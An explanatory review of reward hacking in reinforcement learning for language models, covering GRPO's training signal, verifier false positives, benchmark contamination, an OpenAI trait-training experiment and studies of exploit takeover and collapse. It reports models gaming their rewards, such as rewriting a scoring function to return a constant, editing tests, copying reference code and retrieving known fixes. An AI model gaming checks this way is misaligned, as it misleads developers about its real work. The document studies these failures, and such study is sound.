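# Reward hacking in training and gains on reasoning, coding and instruction-following benchmarks

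## Background: automatic rewards, reward hacking and benchmark scores

Reward hacking occurs when an AI model exploits flaws in the scoring that developers use to train it, earning a high score without doing the task. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that a training change that reduced a model's reward hacking also came with higher scores on science, mathematics and coding tests. The model may have become more capable once it exploited its reward less, the tests may have counted its answers differently, or the gain may be partly due to chance.

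### How automatic rewards train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a problem several times, each attempt is scored, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For early chatbots, the score usually came from a reward model, a second network that had learned from human raters which of two answers people prefer.

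In mathematics and programming, a simpler checker is often enough. It compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against a set of tests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that such checkers avoid the cost and noise of human judgement, but that many give feedback only at the end of a response. A forty-line derivation then gets a single score, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training with such a checker, or verifier, is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the name to Tülu 3, an open training recipe, and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

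DeepSeek-R1 learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which grades each response against the others that the model gave to the same prompt. The grade is the response's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of responses to the prompt, r_i is the reward for response i, the mean is the group's average reward, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread. A positive A_i means response i earned more than the group's average reward. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one run on a 32-billion-parameter model with 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every training step.

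If a model attempts a hard problem eight times and passes once, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the passing response gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If four of the eight pass, each passing response gets only +1. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, attributes the large advantage for a rare success to the division by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

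The training program then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. To keep the update steps small, it limits the credit given for changing a response's probability in a single update, and it applies a penalty that grows as the model moves further from a reference copy of itself.

The formula does not depend on how a response earned its reward. If the one response in eight that passed used a trick, it still gets the +2.65 advantage. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from the theory that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

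### When the reward and the task come apart

The intended reward measures what the designer wants to reward, such as a correct and properly derived solution. The proxy reward measures what the training system actually rewards, such as passing a given set of tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) observes that the two usually rise together early in training, because better work also tends to score better. Under stronger optimisation, the proxy reward can rise without the intended reward rising too. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

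Reward hacking is one of several overlapping terms in the literature that need to be distinguished here. It means earning the proxy reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Jagadeesh and colleagues give an example in which a user wants a better program for detecting attacks on people's identity in online text, but the tests require only a high accuracy score. Their baseline model proposed rewriting the scoring function to return a constant high number, which would pass the tests without improving the program.

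Over-optimisation means training a model so heavily on a proxy reward that the intended reward stalls or falls while the proxy keeps rising. This can happen without the model finding a specific trick. When DeepSeek-AI trained a model against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose over several hundred steps while the model's success on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declined. DeepSeek-AI calls this reward hacking, but the terms are used loosely, and the model may only have drifted towards a style that the reward model overrated.

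Verifier errors come from the verifier itself and can exist before training starts. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects. For example, a verifier that compares text character by character may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi report one checking procedure that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger. A model that gives such an answer because it miscounted gets the reward without reward hacking.

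Whether a response counts as a false positive depends on what the designer intended. A lucky guess is a true positive if the designer wants only a correct final number, but a false positive if the designer wants a sound derivation. A verifier that checks only the last line cannot detect this kind of false positive.

Checkers differ in how often they reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a language model acting as judge with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. When test suites for code err, they tend to accept incorrect code. In one study, an automated attacker was allowed repeated tries at tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. For 28.5% of those tasks, it found a patch that passed the tests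 but was known to be incorrect.

A little algebra shows what such errors cost. Write ρ⁺ for the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong response passes, and ρ⁻ for the false-negative rate, the chance that a correct response fails. On average a wrong response then earns ρ⁺ and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

and since GRPO subtracts the group's mean, the gap is what teaches the model to prefer correct responses. With a perfect verifier J is 1. With the error rates above it is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge, so the judge's signal is roughly half as strong as it should be. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the exact scale.)

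The calculation assumes that errors occur at random among wrong responses and among correct ones, but many do not. Some language models used as judges will approve a response that is just a colon, and a model in training can learn to produce colons. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In that case ρ⁺ rises as the model learns, so an audit before training will have understated it.

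### What the benchmarks measure

Developers judge the trained model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with their own automatic scoring. Most scores in this field are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Evaluators often sample many attempts per problem and average the results to reduce noise. DeepSeek-AI used 64 attempts per problem on the smaller sets.

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

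The mathematics benchmarks use competition problems. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for high-school students. Its answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, so disputes over notation are rare and lucky guesses are unlikely. HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, has harder problems, whose answers can be fractions or expressions with roots. MATH-500 has 500 problems at five levels of difficulty. For all three, a checker usually compares the final answer with a key and ignores the derivation.

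In LiveCodeBench, the model writes programs for recent contest problems, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every test. In SWE-bench Pro, which is closer to a programmer's daily work, the model receives a whole codebase and a description of a bug or missing feature, and must produce a patch (a set of edits to the code). *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,865 such problems from 41 code repositories, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files. Each problem has two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and must pass after the patch. The second group already passes and must still pass afterward, to check that the patch breaks nothing else. The score, called the resolve rate, is the share of problems on which the patch passes both groups.

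IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows explicit instructions that a short program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, according to *LIFT* (2026), a later instruction-following benchmark that also uses programmatic checks. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, compared with 25 types in IFEval. Both benchmarks report a strict score, based on the response as written, and a loose score, based on the response after removing elements such as an opening line or bold type. The programs check only the constraints, so a dull or useless recipe passes if it has the right number of sentences.

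The same kinds of checker produce all of these scores and the rewards in RLVR, so their false positives and false negatives can distort benchmark results as well as training.

### Contamination

A benchmark score can also mislead when the checker works perfectly. If a model's training data contains benchmark questions or answers, a problem called contamination, the model can recall answers it should have worked out. Public benchmarks are especially exposed because developers gather much of their training text from the open web. *Agentic Software Engineering*, a 2025 research roadmap, describes how OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, later warned that contamination was undermining it, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

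Developers can reduce leaks of test questions by cleaning the training data. DeepSeek-AI deleted any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million documents in mathematics alone. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the filter misses paraphrases, so benchmarks released before 2024 may still have leaked into the training data.

Another way to limit contamination is to choose material that developers are unlikely to have in their training data. Deng and colleagues built the public part of SWE-bench Pro from software under licences that discourage commercial reuse, and a second part from private code bought from startups. The private part is better protected, because the public code is still on the open web and its licence is only a legal deterrent. OpenAI's GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of the private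 ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to harder code, but contamination could also explain some of it.

A milder problem arises when developers train on new questions built from a benchmark's own templates. Pyatkin and colleagues found that a Tülu 3 model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench, and they conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's small set of constraints. However, they deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, which must account for part of the gap.

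Contamination distorts a comparison between two models less if they had the same pretraining, because both have seen the same leaked answers. It can still mislead if differences in their later training make one model more likely to recall those answers.

### Exploitation in training and exploitation in evaluation

A model can exploit a checker during training or during a test, and the two can have opposite effects on its score. In training, rewarding a trick makes the model more likely to use it again and teaches it nothing about solving the problem. Reducing exploitation during training can therefore make the model more capable and raise its score on a sound benchmark.

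During evaluation the model's abilities are fixed, and exploitation changes what the score means. Suppose that a model passes a share *a* of the problems with real solutions and a further share *e* through exploits or other false positives. The benchmark reports only the sum:

score = a + e

If a model has 20% real solutions and 5% false passes, its score is 25%. If its false passes then fall to 1% and its real solutions stay at 20%, its score drops to 21%, although the model is as able as before. If its real solutions instead rise to 27% while its false passes fall to 1%, its score rises to 28%, a gain of only three points when real solutions have risen by seven.

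A large share of benchmark passes can be false. *Agentic Software Engineering* cites an audit of patches that GPT-4 wrote for the original SWE-bench, in which the solve rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97% after reviewers inspected the patches by hand. About two thirds of the passes were not real solutions, though many may have been attempts to solve the task that passed because the tests were weak.

The two kinds of exploitation are related because a model can repeat on the test a habit it learned in training. If the exploit works there, it adds to *e*. If it fails, the model has wasted an attempt on a problem it might have solved, and *a* is lower than the model's ability would allow. In that case, breaking the habit can raise the score even when the model has learned nothing new about science or code.

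The opportunity for exploitation varies by benchmark. A model that answers GPQA Diamond without tools can guess or recall answers, but it has no files or tests to alter. On SWE-bench Pro, the model works inside a codebase for dozens of steps and writes code that the tests then run. A fall in exploitation during evaluation could therefore lower the SWE-bench Pro score while barely changing the GPQA Diamond score.

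## The OpenAI experiment: less reward hacking and higher capability scores

Jagadeesh and colleagues designed their experiment to study alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what people want from it. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can also lead it to deceive users and give harmful advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues wanted to know whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They ran capability tests to check that the new training had not made the model less capable, and they report the results in one paragraph and a four-row table.

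### The training data and the baseline

The team had a language model write the training conversations. Each one combined one of 15 traits with one of 12 domains, such as health, law, engineering or mathematics, and came with criteria for a good response. In one example, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes, but the change requires new firmware. The criteria favour a workaround that leaves the firmware alone, or else a reversible update to a few robots that are charging.

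The traits include truthfulness, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) and constraint-honest pragmatism, which means achieving what the user really wants while respecting the limits on how the model may do so. This last trait is close to the opposite of reward hacking. The team did not explicitly train these traits in tasks where the model uses tools, for example to edit and run code.

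The main experiment compares two models trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The baseline trained only on OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement-learning data. For the trait-trained model, the team replaced 5% of that mix with the trait conversations. The paper does not identify the starting model or describe the standard mix, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the standard tasks had exploitable rewards.

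The team also trained three variants. One used only health conversations for its 5%, one left out health and science, and one used the full set of conversations with a different reward.

### Results on alignment and reward hacking

On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406. Some improvement was likely because the training had rewarded those traits. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of a broader set of 53 alignment evaluations that the team had not built from the trait data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. On the 16 evaluations that drew on real user traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points.

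Several of the evaluations measure reward hacking. The trait-trained model hacked less on School of Reward Hacks, whose prompts describe a flawed grading method that the model can exploit. In one example, the model is asked to write a thank-you note and told that the grade depends on the number of grateful phrases. The model also hacked less on a variant of EvilGenie, a test of reward hacking in programming.

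Impossible coding tasks test for reward hacking more directly, because no honest solution can pass. In the public benchmark *ImpossibleBench* (2025), for example, the tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating them. Jagadeesh and colleagues used a different set of impossible tasks, from work by Guan and colleagues on monitoring AI models. The health-only model scored 0.400 and the baseline 0.136, where a higher score means less hacking. The health-only model's extra conversations were all about health, so practice at behaving well in programming tasks cannot explain the difference.

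The model trait-trained on the full range of domains also improved on the impossible coding tasks, scoring 0.364 against the baseline's 0.145 in cases where neither model refused. A model that declines an impossible task has not hacked it, but more frequent refusals cannot account for the improvement. Although the trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline across all the alignment evaluations (23.9% against 13.2%), it refused less often on the impossible coding tasks (1.7% against 3.4%).

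However, an appendix to the same paper reports a much weaker result. The team measured how often each model misbehaved on impossible coding tasks, as part of a test of whether a second model could detect misbehaviour by reading the first model's reasoning. The baseline misbehaved 49.7% of the time and the trait-trained model 47.3%, which Jagadeesh and colleagues describe as similar. They cite Guan and colleagues for both this measurement and the earlier one, and do not explain why the results differ. One measurement cannot simply be the inverse of the other, since a score of 0.145 would then imply a misbehaviour rate of about 85%. They may cover different tasks or count different actions as hacking. Either way, the size of the fall in reward hacking depends heavily on the measurement.

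### The capability scores

The capability results compare the baseline with the trait-trained model after the final training step:

| Benchmark | Baseline | Trait-trained model | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.715 | 0.762 | +4.7 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| HMMT 2024–2025 | 0.662 | 0.710 | +4.8 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.234 | 0.305 | +7.1 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
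| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | +1.2 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

The intervals for GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Pro exclude zero, but those for HMMT and instruction following include it, so the latter two differences could be noise. The largest gain in points was on SWE-bench Pro, where the baseline was low enough that the trait-trained model solved about 30% more problems. OpenAI trained only one model of each kind, so the intervals don't account for how much the results would vary if it trained both again.

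The paper does not name the instruction-following benchmark. Both scores are far below Tülu 3's on IFEval, so the test is probably harder than IFEval or scored more strictly.

These scores are for the model trained on all 12 domains. The paper reports no capability scores for the health-only model, so it doesn't show whether that model's result on impossible coding tasks came with a gain in science or programming.

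### What OpenAI concluded

Jagadeesh and colleagues present the table under the heading "No evidence of capability degradation". They conclude that a developer can improve alignment without sacrificing capability, even when alignment data replaces 5% of the standard training data. They do not conclude that trait training makes models more capable, nor do they propose a cause for the higher scores.

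Neither the main text nor the appendices attribute the capability gains to reduced reward hacking. The blog post by Jagadeesh and colleagues summarising the work gives no capability scores. Their discussion warns that reinforcement learning with a faulty reward can teach a model to exploit loopholes, and argues that rewarding good behaviour can have the opposite effect, but this concerns alignment, not benchmark scores. The idea that less hacking improved capability is therefore an inference from two results in the same paper, and the experiment did not test it.

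### The control with a generic reward

The trait training introduced new conversations and rewarded new kinds of behaviour. To separate their effects, the team trained a variant on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction following.

This control showed no significant improvement over the baseline on any of ten evaluations of alignment, health and mental health. The trait rewards significantly improved scores on seven of the ten. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that the broad alignment gains came from rewarding beneficial behaviour and not from the conversations alone. The comparison supports that conclusion well for these ten evaluations.

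The paper gives no capability scores for the control, so the cause of the capability gains remains unsettled. The charts from Jagadeesh and colleagues also show that the ten evaluations do not include a test of reward hacking, so the control could have hacked as much as the baseline or as little as the trait-trained model. If the control matched the trait-trained model on SWE-bench Pro, the choice of reward would have had little to do with the higher score.

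### Rival explanations for the higher scores

At least five explanations fit the published results. More than one could be true, and the gains in science and programming may have different causes.

The trait conversations may have reduced reward hacking during training. If the model became less inclined to exploit the tests in the other 95% of its training data, it would have earned more of its rewards from real solutions and learned more from the same amount of computation. If so, the trait-trained model should have had a lower hack rate on the standard training tasks, and its lead on the benchmarks should have appeared after the hack rates diverged. The gains should also be largest in subjects where the training rewards are easiest to exploit. The SWE-bench Pro result fits this prediction if the standard mix includes many programming tasks with weak tests. The GPQA Diamond result fits less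 well, unless the baseline had also learned to earn rewards on science questions without sound reasoning.

Other experiments make parts of this account plausible. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed that records real success separately from the reward, real success levelled off or fell once models started to cheat. Faulty rewards also occur in ordinary training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 training examples behind an open coding agent and classified 6.9% as wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded. OpenAI also tested saved versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run. When a fictional grader and another authority wanted different things, later versions sided with the grader more often.

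The most relevant evidence against it is in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026). The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution that forbids gaming an evaluation, then trained it on programming tasks with exploitable rewards. The programming stage raised the original model's hack rate on impossible versions of LiveCodeBench tasks from 3% to 38%, and the models that had learned the constitution still learned to hack. Mixing in rewards for following the constitution, much as OpenAI mixed in its trait conversations, did not reduce the hacking. But they chose tasks that were easy to exploit, so the pressure to cheat was probably stronger than in OpenAI's standard mix.

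Higher capability could also be the cause of less reward hacking rather than the result, since a more capable model can solve more tasks honestly and has less to gain from cheating. Impossible tasks largely avoid this problem because even a highly capable model can't pass them honestly.

A second explanation is that the traits raise the scores directly. OpenAI's criteria rewarded the model for stating its assumptions, correcting itself and not claiming more than it could support. A model with those habits may catch an error in a physics calculation or reread a bug report before editing the code. It may also stop wasting attempts on exploits that fail. If this explanation is right, the scores should rise even where the training rewards had no flaws, and the model's responses should contain more checking and fewer failed exploits.

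This would explain the GPQA Diamond gain more naturally than reduced hacking does, but similar training has not raised scores in other studies. After Khursheed and colleagues taught their models the constitution, the models hacked less on School of Reward Hacks but scored about the same as the original model on GPQA and IFBench. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding text about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points. These results are only weak evidence against the explanation, because neither method specifically rewarded careful reasoning on difficult cases, whereas OpenAI's did.

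A more varied data mix could also have helped, whatever the reward. The trait conversations cover many subjects and require judgement, which may have kept the model from specialising too narrowly in problems with a single checkable answer. If so, the control with the generic reward should show similar capability gains, because it trained on the same conversations. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) provides limited support for this explanation. It reports that scores on separate tests of code editing, mathematics and instruction following stayed level or rose modestly after reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks. That comparison shows only that such training need not harm other skills. To explain OpenAI's result, the trait conversations would have to be more useful than the standard data they replaced.

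The trait-trained model may instead have become better suited to the benchmarks' scoring. One of the 15 traits is giving useful answers within tight limits on length and format, which could reduce the number of correct answers that a checker marks wrong. The model also did better on a test of unnecessary requests for clarification. On SWE-bench Pro, a model that stops to ask a question instead of writing a patch gets no credit, even if it could have fixed the bug. If this explains the gain, the gain should shrink when graders accept any clear form of the right answer and give both models another chance to finish incomplete work. The small change in instruction following is weak evidence against this explanation, since better control of format should help most there.

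Finally, the difference could be due to chance. Two models trained by the same recipe can differ in ability because their training examples arrive in a different order or because they try different solutions early on. One lucky run could raise several benchmark scores together, so the four gains in the table are not independent evidence. If chance explains the result, the trait-trained model's advantage should shrink or reverse when OpenAI repeats both runs.

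### Missing measurements

The most useful missing measurement is how often each model hacked the standard tasks during training. Less hacking on tests after training does not show that the model earned fewer false rewards while learning. If both models hacked the standard tasks equally often, reduced hacking in training could not explain the capability gains. That explanation would become more likely if the trait-trained model hacked them less, although its more careful habits might still have raised the scores independently.

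OpenAI may already have some of the relevant data, because Jagadeesh and colleagues ran the capability tests throughout training but published only the final scores. The earlier scores could show whether the gap appeared suddenly or grew steadily, and whether it followed a change in hacking.

Capability scores for the three variants would also help. A gain in the control with the generic reward would suggest that the conversations themselves were the cause. A gain in the health-only model would make direct practice with engineering or mathematics conversations an unlikely cause. Because all the variants share 95% of their training data, their scores would also roughly show how much separate runs differ. Repeated runs of the two main models would measure that variation properly. Experiments that directly vary the opportunity to hack could test the cause.

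The paper also does not report whether OpenAI ran SWE-bench Pro in a sealed harness, a test environment without access to known solutions. This could matter a great deal, because Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that in 63% of its successful solutions, one leading model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. If retrieved fixes raised one model's score more than the other's, the real gain in programming ability was larger or smaller than 7.1 points.

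## How exploiting the reward during training holds back real ability

If reduced reward hacking explains OpenAI's higher scores, exploiting rewards during training must have held the baseline model back. This is likely under GRPO, which grades each response only against the others in its group. When an exploit passes, a real solution to the same problem gets less credit.

### How an exploit takes over the training signal

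Suppose a model attempts a programming problem eight times. One response solves it, three exploit the tests and four fail. Half of the responses pass, so each passing response gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. Three quarters of the total positive advantage therefore goes to responses that exploit the tests.

If the developers block the exploit, the real solution becomes the only success in the group, and its advantage rises to about +2.65. Training then discourages the attempted exploits.

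If the exploit stays open, the model produces it more often in later rounds, and the real solution earns less and less:

| Eight responses to one problem | Advantage of a real solution | Advantage of an exploit | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 solves, 3 exploit, 4 fail | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| The same responses with the exploit blocked | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 solves, 6 exploit, 1 fails | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
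| 8 exploit | – | 0 | – |

When six of the eight responses in a group exploit the tests, the real solution gets a seventh of the advantage it would get if the exploit were blocked. An honest attempt that narrowly fails gets an advantage of −2.65, so the model also learns to stop attempting real solutions. Once all eight responses exploit the tests, the standard deviation of their rewards is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

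Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give a formula for this takeover in a simplified model that has separate parameters for each problem and does not divide by the standard deviation. Let p_e be the probability of an exploit, p_s the probability of a real solution that earns the same reward, and V the share of responses that pass. Then

rate of change of log(p_e / p_s) ∝ (p_e − p_s)(1 − V)

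Training favors whichever is already more common, the exploit or the solution, until nearly every response passes and learning stops. In the example, the exploit starts at 3/8 and the solution at 1/8, so the exploit becomes dominant. The solution would have become dominant if the model had solved the problem six times and exploited it once.

### Why hard tasks invite exploits

On a task that is too hard for the model, an exploit may be the only response that earns anything. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, ran into this when they trained models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Each task came with a working version in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and the model had to write a replacement in CUDA. An incorrect kernel scored 0. A correct one scored

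0.3 + (running time of the PyTorch version / running time of the kernel)

In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch version or wrote code that called it, and failed to learn the task. Baronio and colleagues suggest that these hacked kernels were probably the only ones earning a reward, so GRPO's normalisation reinforced them disproportionately.

The scoring rule may have made this worse. A copy of the PyTorch version runs at about the same speed as the original, so it would score about 1.3 if it passed. A genuine kernel that is correct but runs at half that speed scores 0.8. If a group has six copies, one such kernel and one failure, the mean score is about 1.08, so the genuine kernel gets a negative advantage and training would make genuine kernels rarer.

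The team switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which could earn rewards without exploits from the start, but it also found a loophole. On tasks that called for merging several operations into one kernel, it merged the simple ones and left the compute-heavy one in PyTorch. The team then added a check that gave no reward to any response using PyTorch's own operators. In the final evaluation, the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% before training to 82% after.

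Because the team changed both the model and the checks, these results do not show how much the hacking had held back the model's real ability. The smaller model might have failed anyway. If it could not write a correct kernel, blocking the exploit would have left groups of eight zero rewards, and the model would have learned nothing from those either. Blocking an exploit helps directly only on problems the model sometimes solves.

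A more controlled experiment supports the link with difficulty. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. They studied 14 known tricks, such as answering with a single bracket or simply claiming to be correct. The model almost never used these tricks by itself, so the researchers planted them in its earlier training data at different rates. Before each run, they calculated every trick's exposure:

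exposure = responses per training step × how often the model uses the trick × how often the judge accepts it

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, while the trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A serious flaw in a judge may therefore do no harm if the model rarely comes across it.

All 12 runs used hard problems, which the original model had solved about 17% of the time. No run on easy problems, which it had solved about 76% of the time, led to exploitation. The judges accepted the tricks equally often on both sets. But few other responses passed on the hard problems, so a successful trick earned about 2.6 times as much advantage there as on the easy ones. The two sets also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

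A model can learn the most from hard problems that it occasionally solves. These are also the problems where it is most likely to come to rely on exploits, so exploits hold back learning more than one would expect from their overall frequency.

### Over-optimisation of learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, before RLVR became common. They studied how far a developer can train a language model against an imperfect reward model before the language model's real quality falls. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the large one.

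Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In experiments with both methods, the true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

The team plotted the true reward against the distance from the starting model:

d = √KL(optimised model ‖ starting model)

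KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For responses drawn from the optimised model, it is the average logarithm of how much more likely that model is to give the response than the starting model was. It is zero if nothing has changed, and grows as the optimised model favours responses that the starting model rarely gave. The true reward R followed

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

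Here α describes the early improvement and β the strength of over-optimisation. Under these formulas, the true reward peaks at a distance of α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. A smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it further out. Gao and colleagues found that β shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. They fitted the best-of-n formula to data with up to 1,000 samples, and it still held at 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

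With automatic verifiers too, a model can keep raising its proxy reward after its real performance has stopped improving. The formulas carry over less well, because they describe a learned score that becomes gradually less reliable as responses drift away from familiar ones. A test suite only passes or fails a program, and one loophole can turn many failures into passes at once. The damage then depends on the loophole and on whether the model finds it, which neither α nor β captures. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down once models can actively manipulate the proxy, which a model that edits its own tests already does.

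### Plateau, divergence and collapse

Exploitation can lead to a plateau, divergence or collapse, and a single run can pass through all three. In a plateau, as Gupta and Joshi use the term, the true reward stalls while the proxy reward rises. In divergence, the true reward declines while the proxy rises, as in the later part of Gao and colleagues' curves. In collapse, real performance falls to a very low level, often close to zero.

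*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reward and response quality diverging in models that answer questions about images. The crudest reward in the study favoured refusing to answer. When a 2-billion-parameter model was trained on it, the reward rose steadily, but a much larger model used as a judge rated the responses after training almost a point lower on a ten-point scale than those from before. The judge classified 42.6% of the responses as reward hacking. For a 32-billion-parameter model the share was 18.3%, but more than half of its responses were still worse than before training.

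Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced both a plateau and a collapse on the same task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers. The verifier's only error was to accept any response containing a chosen trigger word. The researchers could check every answer exactly, so they always knew the models' real accuracy.

When trained with a perfect verifier, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 20.6% to 85.6% accuracy. When the word "python" also earned the reward, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, and when the word was "Certainly", it ended at 64.3%. An OLMo model with 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern, ending at 93.5% with the perfect verifier, 2.0% with "python" and 54.3% with "Certainly".

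The two words had such different effects because training reinforced each word along with the behavior that accompanied it. The "Certainly" models opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. The "python" models wrote code that they could not run and made up its output.

The model that plateaued also kept more ability than its single-attempt score indicates. With 16 attempts per question, the Qwen model trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 91.0% for the one trained with a perfect verifier and 86.2% for the untrained model. On this task, training with the perfect verifier mainly made the model more reliable, and the exploit removed much of the incentive to improve reliability. By contrast, the "python" model solved only 4.0% of the questions in 16 attempts.

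A trigger is less dangerous when it earns the false reward only some of the time. When "python" earned the false reward half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. At 80%, the Qwen model began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. A correct answer always earns its reward, so once a model can solve more than half of the problems, it earns more by solving them than by using a trigger that works half the time. The models may have reached that point before the trigger became common in their answers.

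### What makes a trigger harmful

To find a more general rule, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 further models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the phrase appeared before training and on its conditional advantage:

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain the phrase t

A*(y) is the advantage that a response would get from a perfect verifier. C(t) is positive if responses containing the phrase are correct more often than the others, and negative if they are correct less often. Four of the phrases illustrate the possible combinations:

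| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Rewarding a common phrase that tends to appear in wrong answers causes a collapse. The model trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. A rarer phrase of this kind does little harm because it tends to disappear as the model learns to solve the task. Phrases that tend to appear in correct answers become more common as the model gets more answers right. Once nearly every response contains the phrase, nearly every response passes, and accuracy stops rising.

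Gupta and Joshi summarise the rule as conditional advantage times initial frequency. Of the four phrases, "reason step by" has the most negative product, which matches the collapse, but the product does not rank the other outcomes correctly. The model trained with "let me verify" ended up more accurate than the one trained with "to the result", even though the first phrase has a negative product and the second a positive one. Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately, which fits their results better. Even their rarer phrases appeared in about one response in twenty, so the results provide little evidence about exploits that a model almost never produces.

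A verifier's initial error rate does not reliably predict how much harm it does. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one led to a plateau. A stricter verifier that accepted near misses on only one side made fewer errors at first but did more harm, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

### Collapse under model judges

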